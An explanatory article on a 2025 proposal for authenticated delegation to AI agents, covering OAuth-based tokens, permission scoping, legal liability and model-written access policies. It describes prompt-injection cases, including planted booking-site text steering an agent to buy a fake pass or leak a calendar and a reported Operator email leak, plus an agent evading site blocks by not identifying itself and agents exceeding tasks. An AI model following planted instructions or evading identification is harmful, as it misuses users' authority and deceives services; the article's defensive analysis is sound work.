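# Authenticated delegation to AI agents: the 2025 proposal by Tobin South and colleagues

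## Why not let an AI agent log in as its user?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on outside services, such as websites or databases, to carry out a user's task. Many useful tasks, like paying a bill or moving a meeting, require a login. The quickest way to give the agent access is to share the user's own credentials, such as a password, a card number, or a session cookie (the data a browser sends to a website to stay signed in). The agent can then do anything the user can do with those credentials, so an agent asked to find one email can also read or delete the whole mailbox. The website can't reliably tell whether a person or a program is acting, because both send the same password or cookie.

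With authenticated delegation, the user instead gives the agent authority in a form that lets a third party verify the agent, its permissions and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. South, Marro and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an eight-author preprint published on 16 January, sets out a detailed design. Tobin South, Thomas Hardjono, Robert Mahari and Alex Pentland were at MIT, Mahari also at Harvard Law School and Pentland also at Stanford. Samuele Marro was at Oxford, Cedric Deslandes Whitney at Berkeley, and Alan Chan at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. All of them except Dazza Greenwood also signed a shorter version, South, Marro and colleagues' *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025), which appeared in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The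 ICML version moves much of the technical detail into appendices and adds a criticism of OpenAI's browser agent. Both versions describe and argue for a design, but neither includes a working system or an experiment.

### What a service should be able to check

South and colleagues want the party on the other side, whether a website, another agent or a person, to be able to verify three facts:

- it is dealing with an AI agent;
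- the agent acts on behalf of a specific human user;
- the agent has the permissions it needs for the specific actions it attempts.

A login with the user's password establishes none of these. It shows that someone knows the password.

South and colleagues also distinguish three ideas that a password login combines. Authentication confirms an entity's identity. Authorization determines what that entity may do and which resources it may access. Auditability, in their definition, lets all parties inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them, which is narrower than the everyday sense of a record of what the agent did. When an agent logs in with its user's password, the service authenticates the user instead of the agent, then authorizes everything the user may do.

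### How OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect work

Giving an AI agent a password creates essentially the same problems as giving one to any other software, which people did long before agents existed. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for giving third-party applications limited access, lists these problems. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets overly broad access, which the user cannot limit to a period or to part of the account. The user cannot revoke one application's access without revoking every application's, because that requires changing the password. And a break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects.

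OAuth 2.0 avoids the problem by issuing the application a credential of its own. Suppose a user wants an online calendar to show her flights. The calendar is the client, the application that asks for access. The airline's computer that holds her itinerary is the resource server. A third machine, the authorization server, issues the credentials, and the airline may run it or trust someone else's. The usual exchange goes like this:

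1. The calendar sends the user's browser to the authorization server with a request to read her itinerary.
2. She signs in there, so the calendar never sees her password, and approves the request.
3. The server sends her browser back to the calendar with a short code, which the calendar exchanges for an access token.
4. The calendar attaches the access token to its request, and the airline's server checks the token and returns the itinerary.

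An access token is a string that represents a specific scope (the actions and resources the grant covers) and lifetime. A calendar app, for example, can hold a token that lets it read flight itineraries but not cancel a flight. The app can also keep using its token while the user is offline, which suits an agent that works on its own for hours.

OAuth 2.0 has no standard way to tell the client who the user is. OpenID Connect, a layer on top of it, adds one, and many "sign in with" buttons use it. If the user signs in to the calendar with her Google account, Google, acting as the OpenID Provider, authenticates her and sends the calendar an ID token. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* requires this token to contain the issuer, an identifier for the user, the client it is meant for, and the times of issue and expiry. The ID token is evidence that a particular user signed in, while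 the access token lets the client use a resource. South and colleagues describe the ID token a little differently, as something a merchant hands back to the provider to learn more about the user. In the standard, the client makes that request with an access token.

An agent fits the client's role in this scheme quite well, and South and colleagues argue that delegating to an agent need not differ much from how users already delegate to calendar applications. But the 2012 standard provides no way to identify a client as an AI agent or to describe its abilities and limits to the service. The proposal adds two tokens for this, an Agent-ID token and a delegation token, which the next section explains.

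### The stopgaps, then and now

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit in its prompt, such as "spend no more than $400" or "leave the tax folder alone." Enforcement then depends entirely on the model, which may misread the instruction. The model is also open to prompt injection, in which text planted in what an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The service can't help enforce the limit because it never receives the instruction.

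In 2026 users still set most limits in plain language, but the large vendors have added other checks. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which works through websites on a remote computer, by default asks the user before it visits a new site. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it should also ask before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. Claude asks before it first acts on a site, and Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes safety checks that compare each action with the user's request. Both companies warn that prompt injection remains a risk. These checks are an improvement on a prompt alone, but they all run on the vendor's side, where the website can't verify them.

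The same weakness is more serious with card details. A user who wants a flight could paste a card number into the agent's context window, the text the model works from, and tell it to keep to a budget. South and colleagues object that the money is then only as safe as the model is reliable, both in avoiding mistakes and in resisting attackers. They would rather have the user authorize purchases at specific booking services, which already store cards securely and could enforce a spending limit. Vendors have largely accepted that card numbers should be kept away from the model, though this doesn't give the shop a spending limit to enforce. Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI launched in early 2025, handed control to the user for logins and payment details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. OpenAI now tells users never to paste passwords or payment details into the conversation,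 and Anthropic strongly advises against using its browser tools on financial accounts at all.

Blocking websites is more reliable than a prompt because ordinary software can enforce the block whatever the model does, but the block applies to a whole site. Blocking a shop stops the agent from comparing prices there, and unblocking it also lets the agent buy. The company that runs an agent can also monitor and block particular actions, but South and colleagues point out that the service on the other end receives no information about these limits. Site lists are still widely used. OpenAI lets users allow or block individual sites, and Anthropic blocks those it considers high-risk.

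An agent can also identify itself. Browsers and crawlers send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, and a vendor could add the user's name or the agent's permissions to it. South and colleagues consider this insufficient for security and verification because the website cannot check the claim. Any program can send any string or leave out the identifying part.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the agent in its Comet browser. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example with a user-agent string, and restrict them to the public parts of its site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon could not distinguish the agent's activity from a human's. Perplexity had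 declined to use an identifying string, which would have let Amazon block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). A district court barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. It held that under the federal anti-hacking statute the user accessed Amazon, with the agent as a tool, because the requests came from the user's own browser.

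The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the judgment was preliminary, that Amazon may still have claims under its terms of service, and that a court could rule differently on an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The case also shows a problem for authenticated delegation that better cryptography will not solve. A credential is useful only if the agent presents it, and developers have good reason not to disclose their agents if services block the ones that identify themselves. Services would have to offer agents something in return for identifying themselves, most obviously access.

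OpenAI has since begun signing the cloud browser's requests cryptographically. It publishes the keys for checking the signatures, so a site can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT. An impostor cannot copy such a signature as it can a user-agent string. But OpenAI's guide for website operators, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, describes no signed statement of which user sent the agent or what that user permitted.

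The login cookie has lasted better than the other stopgaps. Operator let users sign in to websites and kept the cookies in its browser. South and colleagues call this insecure because it limits the user's ability to revoke access, control permissions and audit the agent's actions afterwards. In February, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described an attack that exploited such a login. Planted instructions sent Operator to a Hacker News account where the user had logged in earlier, and it copied the private email address there and leaked it through a text box. The complaint about revocation is the weakest of the three because users could delete the cookies, though Willison thought they could easily forget to. The complaint about permissions is sound because a session cookie generally gives the agent access to everything the signed-in user can reach.

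Agent products still work this way, and on a larger scale. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, ChatGPT's cloud browser changed on 25 August 2026. The user now types the password into a separate form that the model cannot see, and the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Claude's built-in browser can import cookies from the user's ordinary browser one site at a time, and it labels banking and email sites. Anthropic also offers an extension that works inside the accounts already open in Chrome, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* points users to a similar one. The password is better protected than before, but the agent still acts with the user's whole session.

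An agent can sometimes use a narrower connection instead of the user's session cookies. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app or plugin where one supports the task, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) regularly list new ones, such as plugins for iCloud Mail and Calendar in October. South and colleagues thought the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's widely used protocol for connecting models to tools and data, had only basic access controls, but it has changed since, as a later section describes. Agents seem likely to keep using their users' sessions on websites that offer no such connection. That supports the proposal, but it also indicates how many websites would have to take part.

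### Further uses that the authors claim

South and colleagues think a verifiable credential for agents would do more than replace borrowed logins. Their examples are all hypothetical, and a credential would help more in some than in others.

One problem is that a user's login doesn't show what the agent is unable to do. For example, a physician uses a text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and opens every record, including a video with a specialist's spoken comments. The agent cannot process the video, so it produces a diagnosis from the text alone, and the physician may rely on it. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have called for a human to review the video. This is plausible, but it requires an accurate list and a portal built to act on it, and a well-made agent could warn the physician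 about the unread file without such a credential.

The case for verification is stronger when agents deal with each other. For example, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent might settle a patient's claim between them. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the exchange, but it doesn't show the insurer's agent that the other agent represents the hospital. An impostor could file fraudulent claims, and an insurer's agent that can't rule out impostors could reject valid ones. Each side needs proof of whom the other acts for, which authenticated delegation is meant to supply.

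South and colleagues also want to let some agents into online spaces reserved for people. A site that blocks all bots also blocks the assistant of someone who cannot, or would rather not, use the site directly. With authenticated delegation, the site could admit agents tied to verified humans and block other agents. How much this protects the space depends on what "verified" means. An ordinary ID token shows that somebody signed in to an account, but one person may hold many accounts. A site that wants one agent per human would need a stronger identity check from another source.

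Their last example separates a user's work from their private life. It draws on contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. The user would issue one credential to a workplace assistant and another to a personal one, and services would reject actions that cross the boundary, such as filling in a personal form with facts from work documents. The service that receives the form cannot easily enforce this, because it receives the answer without a record of which document it came from. The document store has to enforce the separation earlier by rejecting the personal credential, and even that works only if the two assistants share no memory.

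## How do the three tokens work, and what do they prove?

South and colleagues' design uses three tokens, each a digitally signed packet of data. One describes the user, another describes the agent, and the third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the agent may do. The signer of each token uses a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the token and whether anyone has altered it since.

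### From login to purchase

The design works in this order:

1. The user signs in to an OpenID Provider.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider as a delegate. This would adapt the existing OAuth procedure for registering clients, and a vendor could do it in the background when someone creates an assistant. Outside services can then ask the provider about the agent.
3. The user issues a delegation token for the agent.
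4. The agent presents the delegation token to a service, together with the other two tokens or references to them.
5. The service checks the signatures, the references, the expiry time and the scope before it grants access.

| Token | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the human user, as in an ordinary login | The OpenID Provider |
| Agent-ID token | At least an identifier for the agent; optionally its documentation, abilities, limits and links to other AI systems | By implication, the OpenID Provider |
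| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the scope, and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation; optionally the agent's goal and addresses for logs | The user in the main description, the provider in an appendix |

The references can be hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from a token's contents. If someone swaps in a different agent's token, its hash won't match the reference.

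Suppose Ana wants her agent to book a flight that fits around her meetings. Her delegation token lets the agent read her calendar and spend up to $600 in total on one booking site, and it expires after 24 hours.

- **Passes:** Three hours in, the agent asks the site to sell it a $480 ticket. The signatures and hashes match, the token is still valid and the price is under the limit, so the site sells the ticket.
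- **Fails:** An hour later, the agent tries to add a $200 hotel room. The tokens are still genuine, but the total would be $680, so the site refuses.
- **Fails:** The agent asks the calendar to delete a meeting that clashes with the flight. The calendar refuses because Ana only allowed the agent to read it.

The site can refuse the hotel booking only if it has a record of the $480, because the token doesn't change when the agent spends money. If Ana had allowed $600 across two sites, neither could enforce the limit without a record of the agent's spending at the other. South and colleagues give a similar example of a browsing agent with a spending limit, but they don't explain who keeps the running total.

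### Whose key, and which role?

In the main description, the user signs the delegation token to prevent forgery and to show that they knowingly granted the permissions. But most people who click "sign in with Google" have no signing key that a booking site would recognise. The appendix avoids this problem by having the provider issue the token. That would be easier to deploy, but the signature then shows only that the provider recorded an approval, and the site has to trust that Ana gave it. South and colleagues also suggest that AI vendors could act as OpenID Providers. Such a vendor could vouch for the user, the agent and the grant, leaving the site with little evidence beyond the vendor's own claims.

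Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, object that existing systems enforce no link between the human and the agent when they issue a token. They propose making that link with the person's face. Software turns a fresh face scan into a string of bits and uses those bits to lock the agent's identifier and scope inside the delegation token. The identity provider can unlock them only with a stored face template that closely matches the scan. On a set of test faces, the best setting accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones. However, the basic version stores the face templates unencrypted. A face scan would be better evidence that Ana was present, but she could still approve a scope she hadn't read properly.

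The agent's role is also unsettled. In most of the design the agent is an OAuth client, which suits a flight-booking agent. But South and colleagues also propose a variant based on User-Managed Access, an OAuth extension that lets a user set one policy for resources on many servers. In this variant the agents are resource servers, which receive requests for access. This could suit someone who wants one set of rules for several agents that hold data, but it doesn't explain how a booking site should check a purchase. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that uses outside services as a client, but notes that an agent can sometimes be both a client and a resource server.

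Agents that deal with each other, like the hospital's and the insurer's in the earlier example, may have different providers. The hospital's agent presents its tokens inside a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement in a standard format. The insurer's agent asks the hospital's provider to confirm the tokens. That provider answers only callers it can authenticate, so the insurer's agent shows its own Agent-ID token, which the hospital's provider checks with the insurer's provider. The agents then repeat the process in the other direction. This works only if the two providers already recognise each other.

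### Forged, altered and stolen tokens

South and colleagues take three threats from *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a paper led by their co-author Alan Chan. In tampering, an attacker changes an ID on its way to the service, for example by raising Ana's limit from $600 to $6,000. The site would notice because the signature would no longer match. In ID spoofing, an attacker invents an ID and attributes it to a trusted author. Signatures stop this too, if the site knows the real author's public key. For a delegation token, this again raises the question of which key Ana signs with.

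Instance spoofing, in which an attacker copies a genuine ID and uses it with a different instance, is harder to prevent because the copy passes the signature check. An instance is roughly one chat session with its user. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests binding the ID cryptographically to the instance's outputs, but South and colleagues point out that even a harmless edit to an output would then invalidate the ID.

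Another remedy is proof of possession, in which the agent shows that it holds a particular private key when it uses a token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that this makes stolen tokens harder to reuse. The method would suit the Agent-ID token, because the agent's owner is supposed to control the agent's keys. But South and colleagues don't describe the agent proving to the booking site that it holds those keys. Without that proof, a thief who copies Ana's tokens could spend whatever remains of the $600 before the grant expires.

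South and colleagues say that OpenID Connect can also give the same agent a different identifier at each service, so that services can't easily combine their records. It can restrict a token to one intended recipient, protect sessions against hijacking, and help a service find the genuine provider. These protections don't automatically extend to the new tokens. If Ana's agent shows the same delegation token to the calendar and the booking site, both see the same references and could link their records. An ordinary ID token also names the client it was issued for, but the booking site may have to check one issued for a different client. Using a separate set of tokens for each service would help with both problems, but the design doesn't require it.

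Dynamic client registration lets a program register with a server automatically and receive credentials. The January 2025 paper says it could prevent impersonation through unauthorized endpoints (the network addresses that programs use to communicate). This claim needs more correction, because nine months later South's whitepaper described a critical security flaw in the way MCP used the procedure. When anyone can register without authenticating, the server accumulates large numbers of clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation. An attacker can also overload the server with mass registrations.

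The two positions are compatible if registration requires a login. In the January design the user signs in first, and that login lets the provider at least connect the agent to an account. The connection is only as reliable as the account, so a scammer with a free email address could still register an agent under a reassuring name.

### A misled agent with a valid token

An attacker may be able to misdirect the agent without touching the tokens. Suppose the attacker plants text on a page of the booking site saying that travellers must also buy a $110 "arrival pass" from a particular seller. If Ana's agent follows the text after buying the $480 ticket, the total comes to $590. The signatures match and the grant is still valid, so the site has no reason to refuse. The attacker could instead plant an instruction to copy Ana's calendar into the "special requests" box of a booking form. The agent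 is allowed to read the calendar and fill in booking forms, so each step looks legitimate, but together they send her calendar to a stranger.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that scoped credentials in general restrict which tools a compromised agent can reach, but don't stop planted instructions from steering it towards harmful actions within its scope. One reason is that ordinary scopes are coarse. A scope such as "email.send" lets an agent send mail, but as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, it doesn't specify the task or the recipient.

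South and colleagues acknowledge prompt injection and claim that permissions limit the harm a tricked agent can do. That seems right, since Ana loses $110 instead of everything in her account. A tighter scope, such as one economy ticket to a named city, would have blocked the pass as well, but she would have had to know those details in advance.

Planted text can also affect the approval itself. Hossen (2026) found in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that browser agents approved access their users had never requested, so a recorded approval may not be the user's own.

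### What an audit log gains

When an agent acts through its user's login, the service's log usually shows only the user. South's whitepaper recommends tokens that separately identify the person who delegated the authority and the agent that used it. In a common token format, these identifiers can go in the "sub" (subject) and "act" (actor) fields. The booking site's log can then record "agent 77 bought a ticket for Ana" instead of "Ana bought a ticket." Ana can tell which purchases she didn't make herself, and the site can block the agent without closing her account. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth without such changes leads agents to reuse the user's own token or rely on overly broad keys, which removes this accountability.

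The log's usefulness depends on what the agent's identifier refers to. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that people working on OAuth have not always distinguished a piece of software from a running instance of it. If "agent 77" means a product with a million users, the site can't block Ana's misbehaving agent without blocking everyone else's. The log also doesn't record why an agent acted, so the entry for the $110 pass would look much like the entry for the ticket. And a browser agent working in Ana's own session may leave no trace separate from hers.

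The record becomes harder to keep when one agent passes part of a task to another. The last service in the chain needs proof of every step back to the user, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that OAuth was never meant to handle such chains efficiently. Cancelling a grant is difficult too. If Ana cancels after an hour, a site that checks only the signature and expiry time won't detect the cancellation unless it also queries the revocation address or receives a notice. South's whitepaper describes revocation as largely unsolved for tokens that agents have already passed to other agents.

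### What a signed grant settles in law

South and colleagues also expect verifiable grants to reduce legal uncertainty. Under the law of agency, a principal can be liable for what an agent does on the principal's behalf. *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), an overview by the law firm Baker McKenzie, distinguishes actual authority, which a principal gives expressly or by implication, from apparent authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to believe that the agent has authority. Apparent authority lets a supplier deal with a company's purchasing manager without first reading the manager's contract. South and colleagues are uncertain how these doctrines will apply to AI agents, but they argue that a service that can verify a grant has less need to rely on appearances.

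A signed grant would be good evidence of actual authority. But signing it is also conduct that a service can rely on, so apparent authority could still apply. Suppose Ana tells her agent in the chat to avoid a certain airline, but the token doesn't mention this. If a site checks the token and sells the agent a ticket on that airline, the token would strengthen the site's argument that Ana has to pay. A broad grant could therefore increase a user's liability.

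The main case that South and colleagues cite gives the tokens little support. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada for a refund after relying on its chatbot's incorrect advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia answered that it was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Low's 2024 email, *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal found that a company can be liable for negligent misrepresentation by a chatbot on its website (Barry Sookman, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

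South and colleagues take the case as a sign that technical and legal mechanisms for assigning responsibility are increasingly necessary. But the chatbot was the airline's own agent on the airline's own site, and the tribunal held the airline responsible without any credential. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a university law journal, argues that existing apparent-authority doctrine covers promises by customer-service chatbots. A credential would matter more where the service doesn't know whom an agent represents, as when Ana's agent arrives at a booking site.

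The argument from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is more promising. According to South and colleagues, 49 US states have adopted this model law, which recognises that automated systems can help form contracts and encourages the parties to agree on security procedures. If one party skips an agreed procedure that would have caught an error, the other may be able to escape the consequences. If Ana and the booking site had agreed to use delegation tokens, and the site sold the $200 hotel room without checking her limit, she would have a reasonable case for cancelling the booking. But the site would first have to agree to the procedure, and the check would catch only errors that conflict with the token, so it would miss a ticket for the wrong day at the right price.

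Flanagan asks who is responsible when an agent exceeds a travel budget. If the signed token includes the budget, it helps answer this, because the site could have refused the sale. If Ana gave the budget only in her prompt, the site did nothing wrong, and the dispute is between her and the agent's vendor. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorized its conduct. A token shows that Ana authorized purchases on the site, but a court would still have to decide whether that covers a purchase the agent made because planted text misled it. The vendor probably can't avoid liability by blaming the AI's autonomy, at least in California, where Baker McKenzie reads a state statute as rejecting that defence.

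Legal scholars have also recently questioned whether the user is an agent's only principal. Lawyers usually define agency as a consensual relationship in which the agent acts subject to the principal's control, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) does in its opening. A delegation token records the user's consent, and revocation gives the user some control. But in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" behind AI agents. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes these as the developers who design and market the agents and keep a hidden influence over what they do. A vendor could steer Ana's agent towards a partner airline even if every token correctly stated that the agent acted for Ana. Lee would adapt existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to address this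 influence.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have given too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with agents. The three tokens help third parties, because a booking site can check what Ana permitted, but they do little to establish loyalty. Kolt (2026), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility and liability. Delegation tokens could be part of that infrastructure, but the law would still have to define what developers owe users.

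## Can plain-language permissions become rules that a machine enforces?

Most people would describe the scope of a delegation token in a sentence, but a file server or booking site needs an exact rule. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the sentence into a rule and that the user approve the result.

### Limiting tasks and limiting resources

Task scoping limits which jobs an agent may perform, such as drafting a financial report. Resource scoping limits which data, tools or services it can reach, such as one folder or one database. The two overlap, because an agent that can't open the financial records can't draft a report from them.

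South and colleagues base permissions on resource scoping. A system can usually list its resources and sort them into groups, so ordinary software can enforce rules about them. If a folder is read-only for the agent, the file server refuses every attempt to change it, even when planted text has misled the model. The server can't enforce "only draft the report" this way, because the read and write requests it receives don't show which task they belong to. Resource rules also work with existing access control systems and are easy to log and audit. Users can still state task limits in plain language, but South and colleagues treat these as guidance for the model.

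The disadvantage is that resource rules match tasks only loosely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a request such as "triage these tickets" states a goal but no limit that a machine can check, and that ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse to supply one. A task may also have no single narrowest permission that is sufficient. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data, for which either of two permissions is enough and neither is narrower than the other.

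South and colleagues discuss five ways to set limits:

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy language such as XACML, which states formally who may do what to which resource | Ordinary software can enforce it reliably | Rules become long, vary between systems and describe open-ended tasks poorly |
| Schema validation, which rejects any output from the agent that doesn't fit a fixed format | Quick to check and easy to log | A rigid format can exclude useful work |
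| Controlled natural language, a subset of English with restricted grammar and vocabulary | Readable, and less ambiguous than ordinary English | Too much freedom brings back ambiguity; too little makes it as awkward as a formal language |
| Approval prompts before risky actions | The user needn't foresee every case | Users tire of them, and the system may ask about the wrong actions |
| Plain instructions left to the model | Anyone can write them, and they can express nuance | Terms such as "sensitive data" are vague, and the model can misread them |

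South and colleagues combine several of these approaches in their own proposal. The user writes plain instructions, a model converts them into a policy language, and approval prompts cover rare or sensitive actions that the policy doesn't settle.

### The projectAlpha example

In South and colleagues' example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but keeps it out of the financial folders. A model then drafts the policy. They don't print one, but a simple version might look like this, with DENY overriding ALLOW:

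```
ALLOW  read, write   /projectAlpha/ and everything in it
DENY   read, write   /projectAlpha/financials2023/
```

The user reviews the model's draft, notices that it leaves out a folder of supplier invoices, adds a second DENY line for that folder, and approves the policy. From then on, the file server enforces the rules without using the model.

A month later, a colleague creates a folder called /projectAlpha/budget2026/. The ALLOW line covers it and neither DENY line names it, so the agent can read and change the budget. The corrected policy was right for every folder that existed when the user approved it, but a deny list blocks only what somebody has thought to name. An allow list works the other way round:

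```
ALLOW  read, write   /projectAlpha/designs/
ALLOW  read, write   /projectAlpha/meeting-notes/
DENY   everything else
```

The server now blocks budget2026 because nobody has added it to the list. It would also block a harmless new folder of test results until the user allowed it, which is inconvenient but much safer. Neither list protects the budget if somebody saves it among the meeting notes.

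South and colleagues say that the model would list the projectAlpha resources and explicitly deny "financials2023", which could describe either kind of policy. They concede that instructions can become outdated as tasks change and new resources appear, a general problem they call contextual drift. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) chose allow lists for a system that turns help-desk requests into network permissions. They also have the people responsible for the affected users and services approve each change, since these people are more likely than a central team to know whether the access makes sense.

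### Passing limits to another agent

South and colleagues extend the procedure to agents that give work to other agents. In their example, Alice is a project management agent and Bob is an accounting agent:

1. The user asks Alice in plain English for some financial data.
2. Alice forwards the request to Bob, with a description of what the user has authorized.
3. Bob translates the description into a rule for its own system: read-only access to the "transactions2025" dataset, limited to the total amount and vendor name.
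4. The system logs Bob's rule, and either the user or Alice approves it.

Bob does the translation because it has better information about its own data. Alice might have no information about whether the dataset exists or what its columns are called. The log also gives the user a precise record of Bob's interpretation.

The approval step is weaker than it looks because, if Alice approves the rule, one model has checked another model's work and no person has seen it. Even a correct rule protects the user only if Bob's system enforces it, and Bob may belong to another organisation. South and colleagues acknowledge that this reliance on third parties can become a critical point of failure. Since then, people working on standards have looked for ways to narrow an agent's authority at each handover without relying on the agents to describe that authority correctly.

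### How often do models write the wrong rule?

South and colleagues left testing the translation to future work. In the ICML version, they list its "questionable" reliability as an objection to their proposal and reply that even an imperfect system would bring concrete security benefits. Whether it would depends on how often the model is wrong, and on whether its errors make rules too strict, which interrupts the agent, or too loose, which grants access the user didn't intend under the user's signature.

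The most worrying results come from *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), in which two Apple researchers had a model translate 372 plain-language access rules into Rego, a widely used policy language. They counted a policy as correct only if it compiled and passed both a style check and tests of permitted and forbidden requests. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the policies were correct. This rose to 50.3% when the process split each sentence into parts, checked those parts against a list of valid terms, and tested the code.

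Some of those failures may be harmless, since a policy could fail on style alone. The results for particular kinds of rule are more informative. The single prompt produced a faulty policy for 62.5% of prohibitions, compared with 12.5% for the longer process. In a typical single-prompt failure, the code refused requests by default but contained no rule that actively prohibited the action, so another rule could still allow it. The model also dropped conditions such as "for their team", or turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. A projectAlpha user relies on a prohibition to protect the financial folders.

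Wessner and colleagues obtained much better results on an easier task. Their models had to identify a user, a service and the permitted devices, decide whether to allow or deny access, and sometimes add a time limit. Ordinary software then updated the policy. Across 450 synthetic requests, the 17 models scored between 24.2% and 96.9%. The best, GPT-4.1, was right on every request that named everything explicitly and on 94.7% of those that only implied what the person needed, such as "gitlab is not working."

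Those scores came from a small network. In larger networks, the accuracy of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell below 20%. It recovered to over 80% when a search step first picked out the relevant users, devices and services, and the best system reached 98.7% with the same step. Comparing these results with the Apple study suggests that a model should fill in a few fields and leave the policy code to ordinary software.

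A related approach skips the written policy and asks a model whether each permission an agent requests suits its task. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues tested this in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025), using GPT-4o on synthetic tasks built from the tools of 12 real MCP servers. Accuracy was 96% for tasks that needed one tool, 86% for two and 72% for three. On the three-tool tasks, the model rejected 43% of the requests for tools that the task needed, and about a fifth of the requests it approved were for tools that the task didn't need.

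*CAPMAS* (2026) reports a better result from a small model trained for this job. The model retrieved the full set of privileges for about 91% of requests while selecting at most ten of 3,176 tools. However, its selections can include tools that the task doesn't need, and the developers have to retrain it when services change.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now well behind the best models, so current error rates are probably lower. But none of these tests includes the user who reviews the draft, so they don't measure the whole procedure that South and colleagues propose.

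They also mostly use honest inputs. South and colleagues concede that prompt injection could make a model write or accept a broader policy than the user intended, which ordinary software would then enforce. They suggest keeping permission instructions separate from the ordinary chat, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A dishonest supplier could also write a tool description that makes a deletion tool look harmless. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a system in which a model reads each tool's description and decides which of the user's rules applies. On a deliberately difficult set of tools, it failed to stop 14% of those that a "never" rule should have blocked. Yan didn't test misleading descriptions.

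### Will users read what they approve?

The user's review is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but South and colleagues admit that users may miss subtle errors, especially as policies get longer. One remedy is to translate each rule back into English. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that does this, has a model compare the translation with the original, and sends doubtful rules to a person. In the projectAlpha case, "the agent may open every folder except financials2023" would be easier to question than two lines of policy code.

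South's whitepaper warns that users will face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and will start approving them by reflex. It recommends setting broad policies in advance and asking a person only about unusual or risky actions. It also suggests that users approve a plain statement such as "Book my travel for the upcoming conference" while the system works out the detailed permissions. That would save users a lot of reading, but it would remove the step in the January design where they could catch a mistranslation.

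There is already evidence of approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often users catch mistakes.

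Yan's experiment tests whether rules set in advance work better. In it, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, which included spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

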